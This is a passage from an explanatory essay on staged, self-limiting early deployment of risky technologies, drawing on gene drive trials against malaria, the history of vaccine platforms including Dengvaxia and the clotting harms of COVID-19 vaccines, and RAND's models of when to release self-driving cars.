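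## Gene drives: releasing self-limiting versions first

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to nearly all of its carriers' offspring, instead of the usual half. Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria, either to shrink the populations of mosquitoes that transmit it or to spread genes that stop the parasite from developing inside the mosquitoes.

Mosquitoes, like people, have two copies of most chromosomes. An engineered drive on one copy of a chromosome contains the instructions for making CRISPR, plus any other gene that researchers want to spread. In the cells that become eggs or sperm, CRISPR cuts the other copy at the matching place, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. Every egg or sperm then carries the drive, and the process repeats in the next generation.

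Sometimes the cell rejoins the cut ends without copying anything. This usually leaves a mutation that CRISPR no longer recognises, so the drive can't cut there again. If copying succeeds with probability *P*, a mosquito with one copy passes the drive to (1 + *P*)/2 of its offspring. Half would have inherited it anyway, and copying adds a fraction *P* of the other half.

Suppose one mosquito carries a single copy of the drive, every pair of parents leaves two surviving offspring, and carriers always mate with non-carriers.

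| Generation | Descendants | Carriers of an ordinary gene | Carriers if copying works half the time | Carriers if copying always works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Grandchildren | 4 | 1 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Great-grandchildren | 8 | 1 | 3.4 | 8 |

Drives usually make their carriers somewhat less fit. If carriers have *f* times as many offspring as other mosquitoes, the number of carriers is multiplied by *f*(1 + *P*) each generation while the drive is rare, so the drive spreads if *f*(1 + *P*) is above 1. In published experiments, *P* ranged from 37% to 99%. Even at 37%, a drive would spread unless it reduced its carriers' number of offspring by more than 27%.

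### Why a small trial may not stay small

A small drug trial limits harm because the drug stays in the patients, but a strong gene drive released in one village could spread to the whole species. *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018) simulated small releases into a wild population of 500. When the drive copied itself only half the time and reduced its carriers' fitness by 10%, releasing ten animals almost guaranteed that it would establish itself. Species with large broods need bigger releases because fewer individuals become parents, but about 33 malaria mosquitoes would be enough, according to the paper's formula.

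The simulated drives also escaped easily. When the researchers divided the population into five groups and released carriers into one, the drive was almost certain to escape that group even if only one individual migrated between groups every two generations.

Some scientists had hoped that resistant mutations would prevent this. In the model, resistance kept the drive from reaching every animal, but the drive still peaked at about 35% of the population. To keep the peak below 10%, more than half the population had to be resistant before the release.

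Kevin Esvelt, a co-author, had helped to propose CRISPR gene drives and had suggested using them to remove invasive animals. These results changed his mind, and he called that suggestion "an embarrassing mistake" (Zimmer, 2017).

*Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) discusses New Zealand's goal of eliminating its rats by 2050. Rats carrying a gene drive would live there for several years before dying out, long enough for a few to stow away on ships. People might also take them abroad on purpose, since rats cost the United States an estimated $19 billion a year. Somebody had already smuggled a rabbit-killing virus into New Zealand to reduce the damage from rabbits.

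In 2016 the US National Academies endorsed the idea of field trials, but Esvelt and Gemmell thought a safe field trial of a standard drive was probably "an oxymoron". They advised scientists to build such drives only against plagues like malaria, and only where all the affected countries might realistically agree to their use.

The 2018 model covers only drives that alter a population, not those meant to shrink it. A drive that makes females infertile might destroy its local population before any carrier left. However, Noble and colleagues noted that an earlier model of such drives had predicted similar numbers of carriers over time, so these drives might escape about as easily as those that alter a population.

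### Drives that run out

One way to keep a trial local is to start with a drive that stops by itself. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (Noble, Min et al., 2019) proposes splitting the drive into several parts on different chromosomes. In a three-part chain, part C makes the cell copy part B, and B makes it copy part A, which contains the useful gene. Nothing copies C, so only half of a carrier's offspring inherit it. Descendants without C stop copying B, and later descendants without B stop copying A.

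In the mosquito family above, if copying always worked, an average of one descendant per generation would carry C. Over the first three generations, 2, 3 and then 4 descendants would carry B, and 2, 4 and then 7 would carry A. After ten generations, 56 mosquitoes would carry A, the daisy chain's useful gene, while a standard drive would have 1,024 carriers. If carrying the useful gene reduces a mosquito's offspring by 10%, the number of carriers peaks at about 26 after about 19 generations and then falls to zero. With the same reduction, the number of mosquitoes carrying a standard drive still multiplies by 1.8 each generation until there are none left to convert.

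Daisy chains can still spread into neighboring populations. In a simulation of five populations in a row, a three-part chain spread the useful gene to nearly all of the first population, about 80% of the second and 20% of the third, but hardly any of the other two. A standard drive spread throughout all five. A genetic accident could also join the chain into a "necklace" that spreads indefinitely. Noble and colleagues developed more varied guide sequences to make such accidents less likely, but said researchers still had to test whether the drives stay stable in large animal populations.

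Another design, the threshold drive, spreads only where carriers exceed a certain share of the population, often about half, so a few migrants can't establish it elsewhere. The company Oxitec uses no drive in its modified version of the mosquito that spreads dengue. The released mosquitoes' daughters die young, and their sons pass the modification to only half of their offspring, so the modification fades once releases stop.

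For malaria, self-limiting drives are less developed than standard ones. According to *The Promise and Challenge of Genetic Biocontrol Approaches for Malaria Elimination* (James and Santos, 2023), standard drives had already wiped out malaria mosquitoes in large indoor cages, while self-limiting drives for these species were mostly theoretical. Researchers who want to release a self-limiting drive first therefore have to finish developing one.

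Researchers could then release a daisy-chain drive locally to test whether the useful gene works in wild mosquitoes. They could not learn from this test how far a standard drive would spread, or how much resistance would build up over many more generations.

### Testing in four phases

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a gradual approach for all genetically modified mosquitoes. WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes*, which it revised in 2021, has four phases:

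1. Tests in laboratories and indoor cages.
2. Field tests in large cages, or in places isolated by geography or climate.
3. Open field trials.
4. Monitoring after a public health programme starts using the mosquitoes.

Developers have to meet safety and efficacy requirements, assess the risks again and obtain approval before each new phase. This resembles the graded containment that scientists agreed on at Asilomar, but a strong drive could spread internationally during the second phase without anyone approving the third.

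James and Santos think thorough insecticide spraying might stop a drive after a small, isolated release. Researchers are also developing genetic methods for overwriting or disabling drives, but have not tested them adequately in living animals. The public may also be reluctant to accept a second genetic release to fix one that has just gone wrong.

### Sterile males in Bana

Target Malaria, a research consortium led by Imperial College London, is developing gene drives to shrink mosquito populations in Africa. For its first release, in Burkina Faso in July 2019, it used sterile males without a drive. *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal* (Yao, Millogo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team released 14,850 males, which don't bite, in the village of Bana. About 6,428 were modified and sterile, and the rest were their unmodified brothers.

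The team marked the mosquitoes with red fluorescent powder, then spent 20 days catching mosquitoes in mating swarms and houses. It recaptured 527 marked mosquitoes, 145 of them modified. Modified males had about a 68% chance of surviving each day, compared with 84% for their unmodified brothers, and the team caught the last modified male on day 11. Both kinds joined swarms of wild males, but the study did not measure how well they mated. Over the next seven months, researchers tested 1,090 mosquitoes and found none with the modification.

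The release of sterile males gave the team practice at rearing, transporting and tracking modified mosquitoes, and at getting a release approved. These skills would carry over to a gene drive, but the release couldn't test how well a drive copies itself in the wild, how quickly resistance to it appears or how it moves between villages.

The monitoring would also have been inadequate for a gene drive. By the rule of three, finding no carriers in 1,090 samples is good evidence that fewer than about 0.3% of mosquitoes carried the modification. The team estimated that Bana had 28,000 to 37,000 adult males at the time of the release, so 80 to 100 carriers could have gone unnoticed among the males alone. This hardly matters when the carriers are sterile, but a few dozen mosquitoes with a drive might be enough for the drive to start spreading.

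### The raid in 2025

Target Malaria's next strain was fertile but still had no gene drive. Its males fathered almost only sons, so the modification could persist for several generations before fading. According to Target Malaria (2025), the national biosafety and environmental agencies approved a release in July 2025, and an ethics committee and the local communities agreed to it. *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) reports that the team released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan on 11 August.

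A week later, police raided the project's partner institute. According to an opinion piece in The Observer, they sealed laboratories and searched researchers' vehicles for mosquitoes. On 22 August the government stopped all the project's work in the country. Scientists destroyed their remaining mosquitoes, and a government team sprayed insecticide in Souroukoudingan to kill the released ones, according to T-invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025).

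The government cited a lack of public support. *Burkina Faso grounds Gates-backed mosquito project amid sovereignty, ethics row* (The North Africa Post, 2025) reports that civil society groups had complained of ecological risks, ethical problems and secrecy. T-invariant blames Russian disinformation. These explanations can both be true, since a disinformation campaign can exploit real worries about foreign organisations altering a country's wildlife.

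Nobody has yet released a gene drive mosquito into the wild, according to Target Malaria's *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026). The consortium hopes to run field trials in an African country by 2030. In August 2026, Think Global Health reported that Target Malaria was still working in Uganda with mosquitoes that have no drive, but had no releases planned. In Tanzania, scientists had developed mosquitoes with malaria-blocking genes that could later become part of a drive, and Equatorial Guinea was considering gene drives for its malaria programme.

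### Trust, or a target for opponents

Target Malaria had spent 13 years in Burkina Faso and believed it had earned the trust of local communities. Their agreement to the 2025 release is some evidence that it had. But neither their agreement nor the regulators' approval protected the project from a national dispute.

Opponents had objected before any mosquitoes left the laboratory. Moloo (2018) argued that Target Malaria had not obtained proper consent, and described the planned release of sterile males as a step towards gene drives. This was a fair description, since Alliance for Science's *WHO issues new guidelines for GM mosquito R&D* (2021) says the 2019 release served to prepare local staff for future trials. The sterile males therefore attracted people's opposition to gene drives, while revealing little about how a drive would behave. But keeping them in the laboratory might not have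 helped, because the opposition began before the release.

The halt also affected countries that had no part in the dispute. In GeneConvene's *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research*, the head of Target Malaria's work in Uganda says the halt surprised scientists there. It threatened to delay their studies, raise costs and deprive them of data from Burkina Faso. Esvelt and Gemmell had worried that an unauthorised release would cause a backlash, but here an authorised release of mosquitoes without a drive set the field back.

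### Malaria deaths and a release that nobody can undo

WHO estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024. If a gene drive could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 61,000 more deaths, and if it could prevent half, about 305,000. Rosen (2026) argues in *Mosquitoes are a choice* that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and that people only need the courage to use it. Esvelt, despite his warnings, told Zimmer that he would support a malaria drive if his own children lived in Africa.

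How much harm delay causes depends on whether the drive works and on what else can prevent malaria. Several mosquito species transmit the disease in Africa, so a drive against one might prevent few deaths where others are common. Burkina Faso's health facilities recorded 32% fewer malaria cases in 2025 than in 2024, according to TechNet-21's *Burkina Faso records an exceptional 32% decline in malaria cases in 2025*, even though the country had stopped the mosquito project. Elsewhere, insecticide resistance and funding shortages are weakening the existing tools, which makes delay more harmful.

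But a drive could spread to countries that never agreed to it, and nobody has shown that a released drive can be removed. Even someone who counts only malaria deaths has a reason to be careful. Esvelt and Gemmell expected an unauthorised release to delay useful gene drives by a decade or more. If a failed trial delayed them by ten years, an extra year of testing would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a failure by more than ten percentage points. If a failure could also do lasting ecological harm, a smaller reduction would justify the extra year.

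Waiting to release a gene drive would not make it spread faster, because its speed depends on how mosquitoes breed and travel. The overhang argument therefore gives little reason to hurry. Delay could still become dangerous if strong drives get easier to build, since one person with a few dozen mosquitoes might then start a release that no government had approved.

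## Vaccine platforms: practice before a pandemic

Unlike a gene drive, a vaccine dose normally stays in the person who receives it, so doctors can try a new kind of vaccine on a few dozen volunteers without exposing anyone else. Their findings can apply to other diseases if the vaccine uses a platform, a delivery method that developers reuse by swapping in a new target, usually a protein from the surface of a virus. Once the immune system can recognise the protein, it responds faster to the virus.

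Two platforms became prominent during the COVID-19 pandemic, and both get the body's cells to make the protein. An mRNA vaccine contains messenger RNA, a short-lived molecule that cells use as instructions for building a protein. Enzymes in the body quickly destroy bare mRNA, so developers wrap it in lipid nanoparticles, tiny droplets of fat. *Lipid Nanoparticles as Delivery Systems for RNA-Based Vaccines* describes how the droplets protect the mRNA and carry it into cells. An adenovirus vaccine delivers the instructions as DNA, inside an adenovirus that cannot multiply. Jesse Gelsinger died after receiving this type of virus, but his dose was about 700 times the largest dose in the vaccine trial described below.

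Developers can adapt either platform to a new virus by changing only the genetic sequence. This saves time because growing a new influenza virus for a traditional vaccine can take several months, according to *Immune Responses Induced by mRNA Vaccination in Mice, Monkeys and Humans*. Manufacturers can start making mRNA soon after the virus's sequence is published.

### Small trials before 2020

The German company CureVac began the first human trial of a preventive mRNA vaccine in Munich in 2013. The vaccine targeted rabies, which already had good vaccines. *Advances in RNA Vaccines for Preventive Indications* explains that rabies was a convenient test because researchers could compare the new vaccine with licensed ones, volunteers had no earlier exposure to the virus, and WHO had already set the antibody level considered protective.

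The first version of CureVac's mRNA rabies vaccine was disappointing. *Safety and immunogenicity of a mRNA rabies vaccine in healthy adults* (2017) reports that 101 volunteers received doses of 80 to 640 micrograms. Of the 42 who had ordinary injections, only one produced detectable antibodies. Needle-free devices worked better, and 32 of 45 people who received low doses into the skin this way reached WHO's threshold for antibodies. But the antibodies faded within a year, and CureVac's researchers thought the devices were impractical for routine use.

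The company had packaged this mRNA with protamine, a protein, and next tried lipid nanoparticles instead. In mice, half a microgram in nanoparticles worked far better than 40 micrograms of plain mRNA. In a later trial with 55 adults, doses of one and two micrograms both produced the antibody levels WHO requires, according to *mRNA lipid nanoparticle vaccines*. The smallest dose in the first trial had been 40 times the two-microgram dose. Researchers had found a delivery problem that would have been disastrous to discover during a pandemic.

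Moderna, an American company, tested mRNA vaccines against two bird flu viruses between 2015 and 2017. *mRNA vaccines against H10N8 and H7N9 influenza viruses of pandemic potential* (2019) reports on 357 volunteers, some of whom received a placebo. Two 10-microgram doses of the H7N9 vaccine brought 36% of people to the usual antibody threshold, while two 25-microgram doses brought 96%. Neither trial found a significant response from T cells, the immune cells that help clear an infection. *A Systematic Review of Clinical Trials Using mRNA Vaccines for Infectious Diseases* adds that researchers stopped enrolling people for injections into the skin because of frequent side effects.

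Other researchers were working on the target, the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. The spike changes shape during entry. The most useful antibodies bind to its original shape, but a spike made for a vaccine tends to change into the later shape. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that camels pass to people, appeared in 2012 and kills more than a third of diagnosed patients. *Immunogenicity and structures of a rationally designed prefusion MERS-CoV spike antigen* (2017) describes a way to hold the MERS spike in its original shape, which produced more protein and stronger antibody responses.

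The method replaces two of the spike's building blocks with proline, a stiff one. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) report in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* that the same change also stabilised the spikes of the 2003 SARS virus and a common cold coronavirus. They had studied MERS as a stand-in for its family of viruses. Their mRNA vaccine carrying the instructions for the stabilised MERS spike protected mice against a lethal dose of the virus.

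In 2018 a team at Oxford University gave an adenovirus vaccine against MERS to 24 healthy adults. The team used ChAdOx1, a chimpanzee adenovirus, because existing antibodies to a human adenovirus might destroy the vaccine before it worked. Folegatti, Bittaye and colleagues (2020) report in *Safety and immunogenicity of a candidate Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus viral-vectored vaccine* that 22 of the volunteers produced a strong antibody response. Only four of the nine who received the highest dose had antibodies that could stop live MERS virus, and five of those nine had a brief fever. The Oxford team now knew which dose people could tolerate and how their immune systems responded.

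MERS still has no approved vaccine. *MERS-CoV RBD-mRNA Presents Better Immunogenicity and Protection than the Spike-mRNA* reports about 2,640 cases from 2012 to October 2025. These are probably too few and too scattered for an ordinary trial of whether a vaccine prevents the disease. Anyone who judged MERS vaccine research in 2019 by its effect on MERS might well have cancelled it.

### From sequence to authorisation

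Chinese scientists published the sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020. Corbett and colleagues chose the stabilised design within a day, without first testing it in the new virus, and Moderna began making the vaccine for human use within five days.

| Date | Days since the sequence | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2020 | 66 | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 23 April | 104 | Trials of the Oxford and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines begin |
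| 27 July | 199 | Moderna's and Pfizer's large efficacy trials begin |
| 2 December | 327 | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine |
| 8 December | 333 | Britain gives the first dose outside a trial |
| 18 December | 343 | The United States authorises Moderna's vaccine |
| 30 December | 355 | Britain authorises the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine |

Earlier work saved the most time in the first 66 days. Corbett and colleagues say that preparing the cells and purified protein for a traditional protein vaccine usually takes more than a year, while preparing mRNA takes weeks. Researchers also already had a design for a stabilised spike, a delivery method and a rough idea of the dose. Oxford could reuse its adenovirus and its experience from the MERS trial, although its vaccine did not use the stabilised spike.

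The next 277 days made up four-fifths of Moderna's timeline, and previous practice could do less to shorten them because an efficacy trial has to wait for people to fall ill. In Moderna's trial, 185 people in the placebo group developed COVID-19, compared with 11 in the vaccinated group of about the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 11/185, or 94%. These cases accumulated quickly because infection rates were high. Governments also helped speed up the process by paying companies to run stages of testing in parallel and to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

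Older methods were also fast when money was plentiful. The Chinese company Sinopharm used killed whole viruses, a technique more than a century old. It began human trials in April 2020, about a month after Moderna, and won approval in China on 30 December. So the new platforms probably saved less time than the 66-day figure suggests. Their advantage in efficacy was clearer, since Sinopharm reported 79% and *Current Vaccine Platforms in Enhancing T-Cell Response* lists 95% for Pfizer's vaccine.

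Practice did not guarantee success. CureVac had tested mRNA in people before most of its rivals, but its first COVID-19 vaccine was only 48% effective, and the company withdrew it in 2021. CureVac used natural mRNA, while Moderna and Pfizer replaced one of the molecule's four letters with a modified version that provokes less inflammation. Many scientists think natural mRNA forced CureVac to use too small a dose, though newer variants of the virus were also circulating during its trial. CureVac had changed the mRNA's packaging in response to its earlier rabies vaccine trials, but had kept using natural mRNA.

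### An HIV vaccine that raised the risk

Merck's HIV vaccine used adenovirus type 5, a common human cold virus. It produced encouraging T-cell responses in small trials. In the larger STEP trial, about 3,000 volunteers then received either the vaccine or a placebo. In September 2007 the organisers stopped giving the vaccine because it wasn't protecting anyone.

Further analysis found that more men caught HIV in the vaccine group (49 of 914) than in the placebo group (33 of 922). The vaccine contained only a few HIV genes and couldn't cause the infection. The extra risk was concentrated in men who were uncircumcised or already had antibodies to the adenovirus. Scientists still disagree about the mechanism, but one theory is that the vaccine drew more of the cells HIV infects to the places where the virus enters the body.

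The STEP trial showed that a vaccine can provoke the immune response its developers want and still fail, or do harm. The small trials of rabies, influenza and MERS vaccines could not rule this out, because they measured immune responses rather than protection. But the STEP trial also limited the damage, because it had a placebo group and the organisers could stop vaccinating.

Its lesson also influenced the response to COVID-19. In October 2020, four researchers who had worked on such HIV trials warned in *The Lancet* against using the same adenovirus in COVID-19 vaccines where HIV is common. A year later, South Africa's regulator cited the same concern when it declined to approve Russia's Sputnik V, which uses that adenovirus in its second dose.

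### Dengvaxia

Dengvaxia, Sanofi's dengue vaccine, harmed many more people. Dengue has four types, and a second infection is often worse than the first because antibodies against one type can help another enter cells. In a child who has never had dengue, the vaccine can act like a mild first infection, so the child's first real infection resembles a dangerous second one.

Sanofi had tested the vaccine on more than 30,000 children but had taken blood before vaccination from only a small share of them, so it couldn't easily tell who had already had dengue. By 2015, three years into the trials, vaccinated children under six were going to hospital with dengue more often than unvaccinated children. Sanofi sought approval only for people aged nine and over. Some scientists, including the dengue expert Scott Halstead, warned that previous infection might matter more than age.

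The Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren against dengue in April 2016 and reached more than 800,000. In November 2017 Sanofi announced that its vaccine could make dengue more severe in people who had never been infected. Its researchers had used a new blood test to identify those people among the trial participants. Among children aged nine to 16 who had never had dengue, 1.57% of the vaccinated were hospitalized with dengue over five years, compared with 1.09% of the unvaccinated. Among those who had already had dengue, vaccination cut the rate from 1.88% to 0.38%.

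Suppose a tenth of the 800,000 children had never been infected. The vaccine would then cause about 380 extra hospital stays among those 80,000 children and prevent about 10,800 among the rest. Even so, the programme exposed tens of thousands of healthy children to a risk they could have avoided with a blood test. A larger trial would not have solved this, because vaccinators needed to know whether each child had been infected before.

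The Philippine government suspended the Dengvaxia programme, and prosecutors charged officials and Sanofi staff over children's deaths, although investigators had not shown that the vaccine caused most of them. In surveys by Heidi Larson and colleagues, the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018. A large measles outbreak followed in 2019. Measles vaccination had already been falling, so Dengvaxia was only part of the cause. The loss of trust in Dengvaxia spread to other vaccines, so counting only medical side effects would miss much of the harm from a faulty early version.

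### Rare harms in mass use

The COVID-19 vaccines had much larger trials than their predecessors, but the trials were still too small to reveal very rare harms. The two adenovirus vaccines from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson caused unusual blood clots with a low platelet count. The mRNA vaccines caused heart inflammation, which was usually mild and occurred mostly in boys and young men. The rule of three gives the number of vaccinated people needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a given harm.

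| Harm | Approximate rate | Vaccinated people of that kind in the trials behind the first authorisation | Chance of at least one case there | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clots, AstraZeneca, Britain | 15 per million first doses | 12,000 | 16% | 200,000 |
| Clots, Johnson & Johnson, United States | 4 per million doses | 22,000 | 8% | 750,000 |
| Heart inflammation, Pfizer, boys aged 12–15 | 71 per million second doses | 570 | 4% | 42,000 |

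One case did occur in Johnson & Johnson's trial, which the company paused in October 2020 after a vaccinated 25-year-old man developed a clot in his brain. Investigators found no clear cause, and the trial resumed because nobody could tell from a single case whether the vaccine was responsible.

Earlier use of the same platform had not revealed the clots either. By the end of 2020, nearly 200,000 people had received vaccines based on Johnson & Johnson's adenovirus, mostly against Ebola. At four cases per million, we would expect 0.8 cases among them, so there was a 45% chance of seeing none. Many of them also lived where hospitals could easily miss a rare clot. Routine use by several million people in countries with good medical records would probably have revealed the problem before the pandemic, but there was no disease for which that many people needed such a vaccine.

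Once mass use began, doctors found the clots within about two months. The clots usually appeared within weeks of vaccination, unlike the leukaemias after gene therapy, which took years. Several European countries suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021, and Britain soon offered younger adults alternatives. American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in April after only six cases in nearly seven million doses, partly because doctors had learned from the European cases what to look for. By the end of March, though, Britain had given about 20 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine and recorded 19 deaths from the clots.

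Waiting for trials of several hundred thousand people would have prevented some of those deaths, but COVID-19 was killing thousands of people a day. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimate that the vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year. Older people faced so much more risk from the disease than from the vaccine that a long delay would have been a serious mistake. A healthy 20-year-old with a choice of vaccines, however, had good reason to avoid AstraZeneca's.

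### When the danger comes from outside

The case for early vaccines differs from the overhang argument about AI because the later danger is a virus, which a stronger vaccine would protect against, whereas a stronger AI system may itself be the threat. The vaccine case therefore doesn't depend on the speed premise. If restrictions held vaccine technology back for ten years and it then caught up in one, the rapid improvement would be welcome. The pull-forward premise changes too, since the early work is meant to bring the strong version closer.

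Delay is dangerous here because a pandemic may start before the vaccine technology is ready. In 2021 Marco Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has about a 2% chance of starting in any year. At that rate, the chance of one starting during a ten-year delay is about 18%. This state risk comes from viruses and doesn't depend on how advanced vaccine technology is, so waiting doesn't reduce it.

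When a vaccine platform is first widely used in an emergency, hundreds of millions of people may receive it before anyone could see a harm that takes five years to develop. The transfer and containment premises therefore still matter. Small early trials are safest when researchers include a placebo group, record who has already had the disease and follow participants for long enough.

Only the case for practice and standing capacity remains from the overhang argument. Practice on one virus helps against its relatives, and *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* gives another example, in which earlier work on yellow fever and dengue sped up the development of Zika vaccines. But for some viruses, such as HIV, no platform has yet produced a working vaccine. Corbett and colleagues point out that 24 other virus families can infect people. Researchers would need to practise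 on many of these to be ready for an unknown virus.

Standing capacity means working factories, trained staff, trial sites ready for use and regulators who already understand a platform. Maintaining it takes continuing effort because staff leave and idle factories tend to close. Knowledge such as the spike design survives in published papers, but papers aren't enough for a government to restart a production line in the first week of a pandemic. Making a seasonal vaccine would keep a factory in use, and giving it to people would gradually reveal rare side effects.

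### The American cancellation of mRNA projects

On 5 August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced it would wind down mRNA vaccine development at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the agency that pays companies to prepare for pandemics and biological attacks. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. HHS ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed mRNA work from other contracts, and rejected proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. A few projects near completion could finish, but BARDA would start no new ones. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) lists a bird flu vaccine from Moderna and the University of Texas Medical Branch among the cancellations. HHS had already revoked a separate contract in May, worth nearly $600 million, for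 Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections" such as COVID-19 and flu. He said the money would go to safer, broader vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate, and his department named whole-virus vaccines as an example. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) reports that the decision followed months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists.

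Kennedy's claim is partly right about infection. Protection against catching COVID-19 fell within months and fell further with new variants, though protection against severe illness lasted longer. *A Systematic Review of Clinical Trials Using mRNA Vaccines for Infectious Diseases* notes that early trials of Moderna's seasonal flu vaccine also found no clear advantage over a licensed one in preventing disease. But in June 2025 Moderna reported a larger trial in people aged 50 and over, in which those who got its vaccine had about 27% fewer flu cases than those who got a standard one.

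The claim is a weak reason to end pandemic projects. Whole-virus vaccines also lose effectiveness as viruses mutate, and mRNA vaccines are easier to update. A pandemic vaccine is also valuable mainly because it arrives early and keeps people out of hospital, even if many of them still catch the virus. A better reason for cutting the budget would have been that the government had too many similar mRNA projects and too few alternatives. CureVac's failure suggests funding several platforms, and Wildavsky's advice to keep other options available would support that too. But his advice would not support refusing all new work on mRNA, which is one of the fastest platforms.

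Critics of defunding mRNA vaccine research focused on the loss of preparation. Jerome Adams, surgeon general in Donald Trump's first term, said the move was "going to cost lives", according to BioPharm International (2025). Madad, in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, called it a dangerous reversal of scientific progress. Nobody can yet say how many people will die as a result, because that depends on whether a pandemic starts before someone replaces the lost work.

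Companies are also more willing to invest when they expect to sell the vaccines. In early 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's seasonal flu vaccine, then changed its mind. Alvarado (2026) reports in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine* that in June the agency's scientists pointed out shortcomings in the data. The FDA's outside advisers still supported the vaccine unanimously, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. Sales of a seasonal vaccine could keep factories running and staff in practice without a government contract.

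Work on pandemic flu has also continued. *A Phase 1/2 Dose-Ranging Safety and Immunogenicity Study* reports strong, lasting antibody responses to Moderna's mRNA vaccines against several bird flu strains. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund that had also supported MERS vaccines, agreed to pay up to $54 million towards a late-stage trial of one of these vaccines. The department's announcement did not affect its other uses of mRNA. The platform is therefore unlikely to disappear, and a later American government could resume work with better tools than it had in 2025.

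The rest of the country's preparation may be harder to rebuild, and even a vaccine designed in a day needs people to test it, make it and give it to the public. In CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*, experts said the order to staff at the government's main institute for infectious disease research would hobble the response to future outbreaks. Abramsky (2026), in *Experts Sound the Alarm*, reports that states and local communities have lost $11.4 billion in pandemic response funds since January 2025, more than 20 times the value of the cancelled BARDA projects.

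## Self-driving cars: the cost of waiting for a safer version

Delaying self-driving cars, like delaying vaccines, prolongs a harm that the technology didn't create. Human drivers keep killing people, more than 37,000 on American roads in 2016. Road deaths are steady enough for researchers to estimate in advance how many deaths a delay would cause, and one company's cars have now driven far enough without human drivers to test part of that estimate.

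*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compares allowing self-driving cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It uses 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and how fast people would adopt them. Early release usually saved more lives in the short term, and waiting never saved more in the long term.

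RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040, reach 80% of miles after 30 years and save 580,000. RAND, the research organisation where Kalra and Groves worked, discloses that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, but says this did not influence the study.

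### If use does not speed improvement

Kalra and Groves reasoned that cars would improve faster if more people used them, because the software learns from experience on the road. Their model can't test this, because the model's users supply the pace of improvement themselves (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*).

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose adoption and safety both rise steadily, and human drivers would otherwise cause the same number of deaths every year. The ratio between the two scenarios is then almost the same as in RAND's model, and we can change one assumption at a time.

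| Assumption | Lives saved by early release for each life saved by waiting |
|---|---|
| As in RAND's two scenarios | 1.9 |
| Use doesn't help, and cars become 90% safer in 2040 under either policy | 1.9 |
| Use doesn't help, and cars become 90% safer in 2035 under either policy | 1.5 |
| People adopt the delayed cars three times as fast | 1.2 |
| Cars released early never become more than 10% safer | 0.2 |

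Learning from use hardly affects the result. Early release does better mainly because people replace their cars slowly, so releasing self-driving cars 20 years earlier puts many more of them on the road by 2040. If people adopted the delayed cars much faster, most of the advantage would disappear.

Waiting saves more lives only if early release leaves people with worse cars for decades. That could happen if owners kept early models that nobody could upgrade, or if manufacturers stopped improving their cars once they met the minimum standard. In the simplified version, early cars that never improved would have to be at least 45% safer than human drivers to save as many lives as waiting.

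### If early crashes cause a backlash

Self-driving cars that are slightly safer than human drivers still kill people. If such cars had covered 2% of American miles in 2016 and been 10% safer, they would have saved about 74 lives but still been involved in about 670 deaths. Nobody could have identified the people saved, although newspapers could have reported every death.

Kalra warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life in the long run. RAND's figures were 1.1 million lives saved with early release and 580,000 with waiting until the cars were nearly perfect. If a backlash would end self-driving cars for good, and waiting would remove this risk, early release would save more lives on average only when the chance of a backlash was below 47%. Kalra concluded that the right time for release was probably somewhere between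 the two policies.

### Proving that a car is 10% safer

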